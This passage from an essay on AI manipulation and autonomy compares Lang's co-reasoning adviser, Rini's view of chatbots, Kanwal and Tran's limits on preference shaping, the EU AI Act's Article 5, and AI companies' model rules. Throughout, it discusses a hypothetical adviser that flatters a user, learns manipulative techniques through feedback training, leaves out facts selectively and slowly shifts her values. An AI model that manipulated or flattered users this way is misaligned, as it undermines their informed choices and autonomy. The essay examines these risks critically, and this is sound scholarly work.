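Some philosophers would rather change how the AI talks with its user. Lang describes an adviser that keeps one model of the user as she is and another of the person she hopes to become, and gives advice meant to narrow the gap. When she rejects the advice and says she doesn't hold the value behind it, the adviser must work out whether it misunderstood her, whether her values have changed, or whether she is making excuses because the value is hard to live up to. Always sticking to its model would hold her to values she has outgrown, but always giving way would indulge every passing mood.

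Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", in which the user and the adviser owe each other reasons. The adviser can question the user's account of herself but can't veto her decisions. It expects her values to stay the same unless something has changed, and it asks for more explanation of a sudden, large and poorly motivated change than of a small one that is easy to understand. If the evidence is unclear, it waits before revising its model of her. Lang hopes this will protect users against "value hijacking", because they take part in the deliberation and have to face conflicts between their stated values and their conduct.

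Co-reasoning would handle flattery well, as it would an adviser that treats its description of Ana as final. But its burden of proof could work against her. Over 200 conversations, her values might shift towards surgery in steps so small and reasonable that none calls for much explanation. If she then says one morning in June that she wants none of it, the change is sudden, large and hard to explain, so the adviser will ask her to justify it. A rule meant to protect her values would then protect values that the adviser had helped to instil. Lang could reduce this risk by having the adviser compare her current values with those she held at the start, and ask for an explanation of the total change.

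Rini (2023), in *A Talking Cure for Autonomy Traps*, sees the danger in the user's power over the chatbot. Her broadly Kantian view is that autonomy means governing oneself by reasons and answering to others for them. The psychologist Jean Piaget watched Swiss children play marbles and found that those who helped to make the rules followed them better than those who took them as orders. Rini also takes from him the idea that one-way authority harms even the person who has it. A parent who never has to justify an order gets out of the habit of having reasons. Chatbots give everyone this kind of authority, because companies build them to comply, apologise and avoid giving offence.

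Her remedy is to treat chatbots, at least sometimes, as if they were autonomous, even though she thinks they have no minds. She recommends that users ask for a chatbot's opinion, invite it to disagree, take its arguments seriously and demand reasons for its suggestions. This addresses a problem that disclosure and consent do not. Ana might know that her adviser flatters her, have agreed to it and be free to leave, yet still lose the habit of defending her ambition because nobody makes her do it.

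But disagreement on request may be a poor substitute for disagreement nobody asked for. Rini discusses a journalist who got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to declare its love for him, and argues that the chatbot was still complying, because he had asked it to play a darker version of itself. By the same argument, a chatbot that objects to surgery because Ana asked for objections is also complying, and may stop when she has heard enough. Its objections can still be good, but Ana controls how hard it presses them.

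Rini considers the worry that taking chatbots seriously will expose people to manipulation by the companies behind them. She replies that being a target is not the same as being a victim, and that a manipulative motive will come out if the user keeps asking for reasons. This seems too hopeful, because asking for reasons exposes bad arguments much better than selective ones. An adviser paid by a medical college could answer every question with true and relevant facts, and Ana would never discover the facts it left out. A system's explanation of its advice may also differ from the process that produced it, as Lang acknowledges.

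### Limits on how preferences change

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose to govern how AI systems shape preferences over time. Most technical work on aligning AI, they argue, treats preferences as a fixed target, although a system's actions help to determine what people will later want. In their mathematical model, a person's preferences and beliefs are part of the situation that the system changes. The system tries to improve her well-being subject to limits on how it may change her:

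- **Inner coherence:** it must not cause too much conflict among her momentary wants, goals, commitments and values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** at the end of the period, she must not be too dissatisfied with how things went.
- **Bounded influence:** her preferences must not move too far from where they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or a human tutor.
- **Epistemic integrity:** factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences must not be expected to grow.
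- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure the system is about what she wants, the more it should preserve her options and her capacity to shape her future.

This safeguard comes closer to Dworkin's subject than any of the others, because it concerns what a person comes to value and its second limit explicitly refers to endorsement. But that limit measures her dissatisfaction by the preferences she holds at the end. In Kanwal and Tran's notation, *D*(τ; θ_T) must stay below some threshold, where τ is the whole history and θ_T is her final preferences. A system that has shaped θ_T has therefore shaped the standard by which that history is judged. The Ana who thanks her mentor would show no dissatisfaction at all on this measure. The coherence limit has a similar weakness, since an adviser could satisfy it by talking her out of the relief she feels when a hospital placement falls through.

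Bounded influence is a better defence against this, and it also catches slow drift. If each conversation moves Ana's preferences 0.01 units further from the baseline, a limit of 0.05 per conversation would never stop the adviser. Kanwal and Tran instead limit the total gap between her preferences and the baseline at each moment, which would pass 0.05 at the sixth conversation. They describe this as a limit on speed, but it also limits how far her preferences can move from the baseline.

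Distance is still the wrong measure of whether an endorsement is a person's own, because a good teacher may move a student further than a well-timed lie would. The result also depends on the baseline, so a mildly manipulative adviser would look harmless compared with a mentor who isolates his students. Kanwal and Tran present their limits as one possible set and leave the measures, thresholds and baseline open. The limit on factual error would rule out the invented aptitude score, and the limit on empowerment might protect Ana's ability to reconsider, which Dworkin emphasised in 1988. A designer who combined these limits would still need to check whether the adviser's influence depended on good reasons.

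### What the rules prohibit

Article 5 of the AI Act contains the most direct legal ban on manipulation by AI. It has applied since 2 February 2025, and the Commission adopted its guidelines two days later, though they are not binding, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* explains. An amendment published in July 2026 added two more prohibitions to the article, with 2 December 2026 as the date from which they apply, according to the law firm Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). It did not roll back the ban on manipulation, which applies when four conditions hold together:

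1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that they decide differently.
4. This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

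Despite the word "purposefully", no human has to intend the manipulation. The European Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because they succeed in training based on human feedback. Ana's adviser might learn to flatter her this way. The Commission's guidelines make an exception for incidental manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions. The influence doesn't have to be hidden either, unless the technique is subliminal.

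The second condition partly repeats Dworkin's difficulty. The guidelines describe manipulative techniques as ones that aim to influence behaviour in a way that undermines "individual autonomy and free choices", but this doesn't tell an official which influences undermine autonomy. The guidelines are more useful where they mention the exploitation of cognitive biases and psychological vulnerabilities, and where they describe what an informed decision requires. A person must understand her options, their risks and benefits, and the system's possible effects on her own behaviour. An adviser that hid its effect on Ana would therefore prevent her from making an informed decision.

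The law differs most from Dworkin's condition in requiring a changed decision and significant harm. The guidelines mention effects on how people form values, opinions and beliefs, but only as part of the way a system distorts behaviour. Suppose Ana would have applied to medical school anyway, and the adviser has only made her unable to question her pride in it. The adviser has then changed none of her decisions. Or suppose it did change her decision, and she becomes a healthy, well-paid and contented surgeon. She seems to have suffered none of the harms the guidelines list, which are physical, psychological, financial and economic.

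The companion is more likely to fall under the ban. One of the Commission's examples is an app that makes users emotionally dependent and may contribute to suicidal behaviour, and the guidelines recognise that psychological harm can build up over time. But the ban depends on damage to users' health, so it would not apply to a companion that left them cheerful.

There are good reasons for a law to be this narrow. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and an official who could punish a company for making people approve of the wrong things would have alarming powers. Other laws do not require harm in their definitions, but they too protect choices. Brenncke quotes the Digital Services Act, which concerns people's ability to make "autonomous and informed choices or decisions", and a Californian privacy law that covers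 interfaces with the substantial effect of "subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". Dworkin also used the verb "subvert", but he applied it to the faculties with which people judge their own desires.

AI companies' rules for their own models can go further, because breaking them carries no fine. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec prohibits the assistant from steering users to serve its own agenda, whether through psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts or selective emphasis. This would cover one-sided advice that causes no harm. But the rule concerns the assistant's agenda, so it fits badly when a model drifts into reassuring Ana without any aim of its own. A separate rule against sycophancy fits her case better.

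Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model not to exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bypass their rational agency. It also says that influencing someone in a way Claude would not be comfortable disclosing is a warning sign, which resembles Colburn's test.

| Rule | Must there be harm? | Must the influence be hidden? | Must someone intend it? | Does it protect endorsements apart from choices? |
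|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dworkin's condition | No | No | No | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Yes, significant harm | Only for subliminal techniques | No | No |
| Digital Services Act's definition of dark patterns | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's Model Spec, on agendas | No | No | It concerns an agenda of the assistant's own | Not separately |
| Anthropic's constitution, on manipulation and reliance | No | No, but unwillingness to disclose is a warning sign | No | Partly |

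The last entry is "partly" because another of the constitution's tests is whether a person would endorse her reliance on Claude if she reflected on it. Her approval of that relationship is nearer to Dworkin's subject than any purchase or vote. But the test is open to the objection raised against Christman's theory. If a year of conversations with her adviser has taught Ana that sensible people rely on it, she will endorse her reliance on reflection and pass the test.
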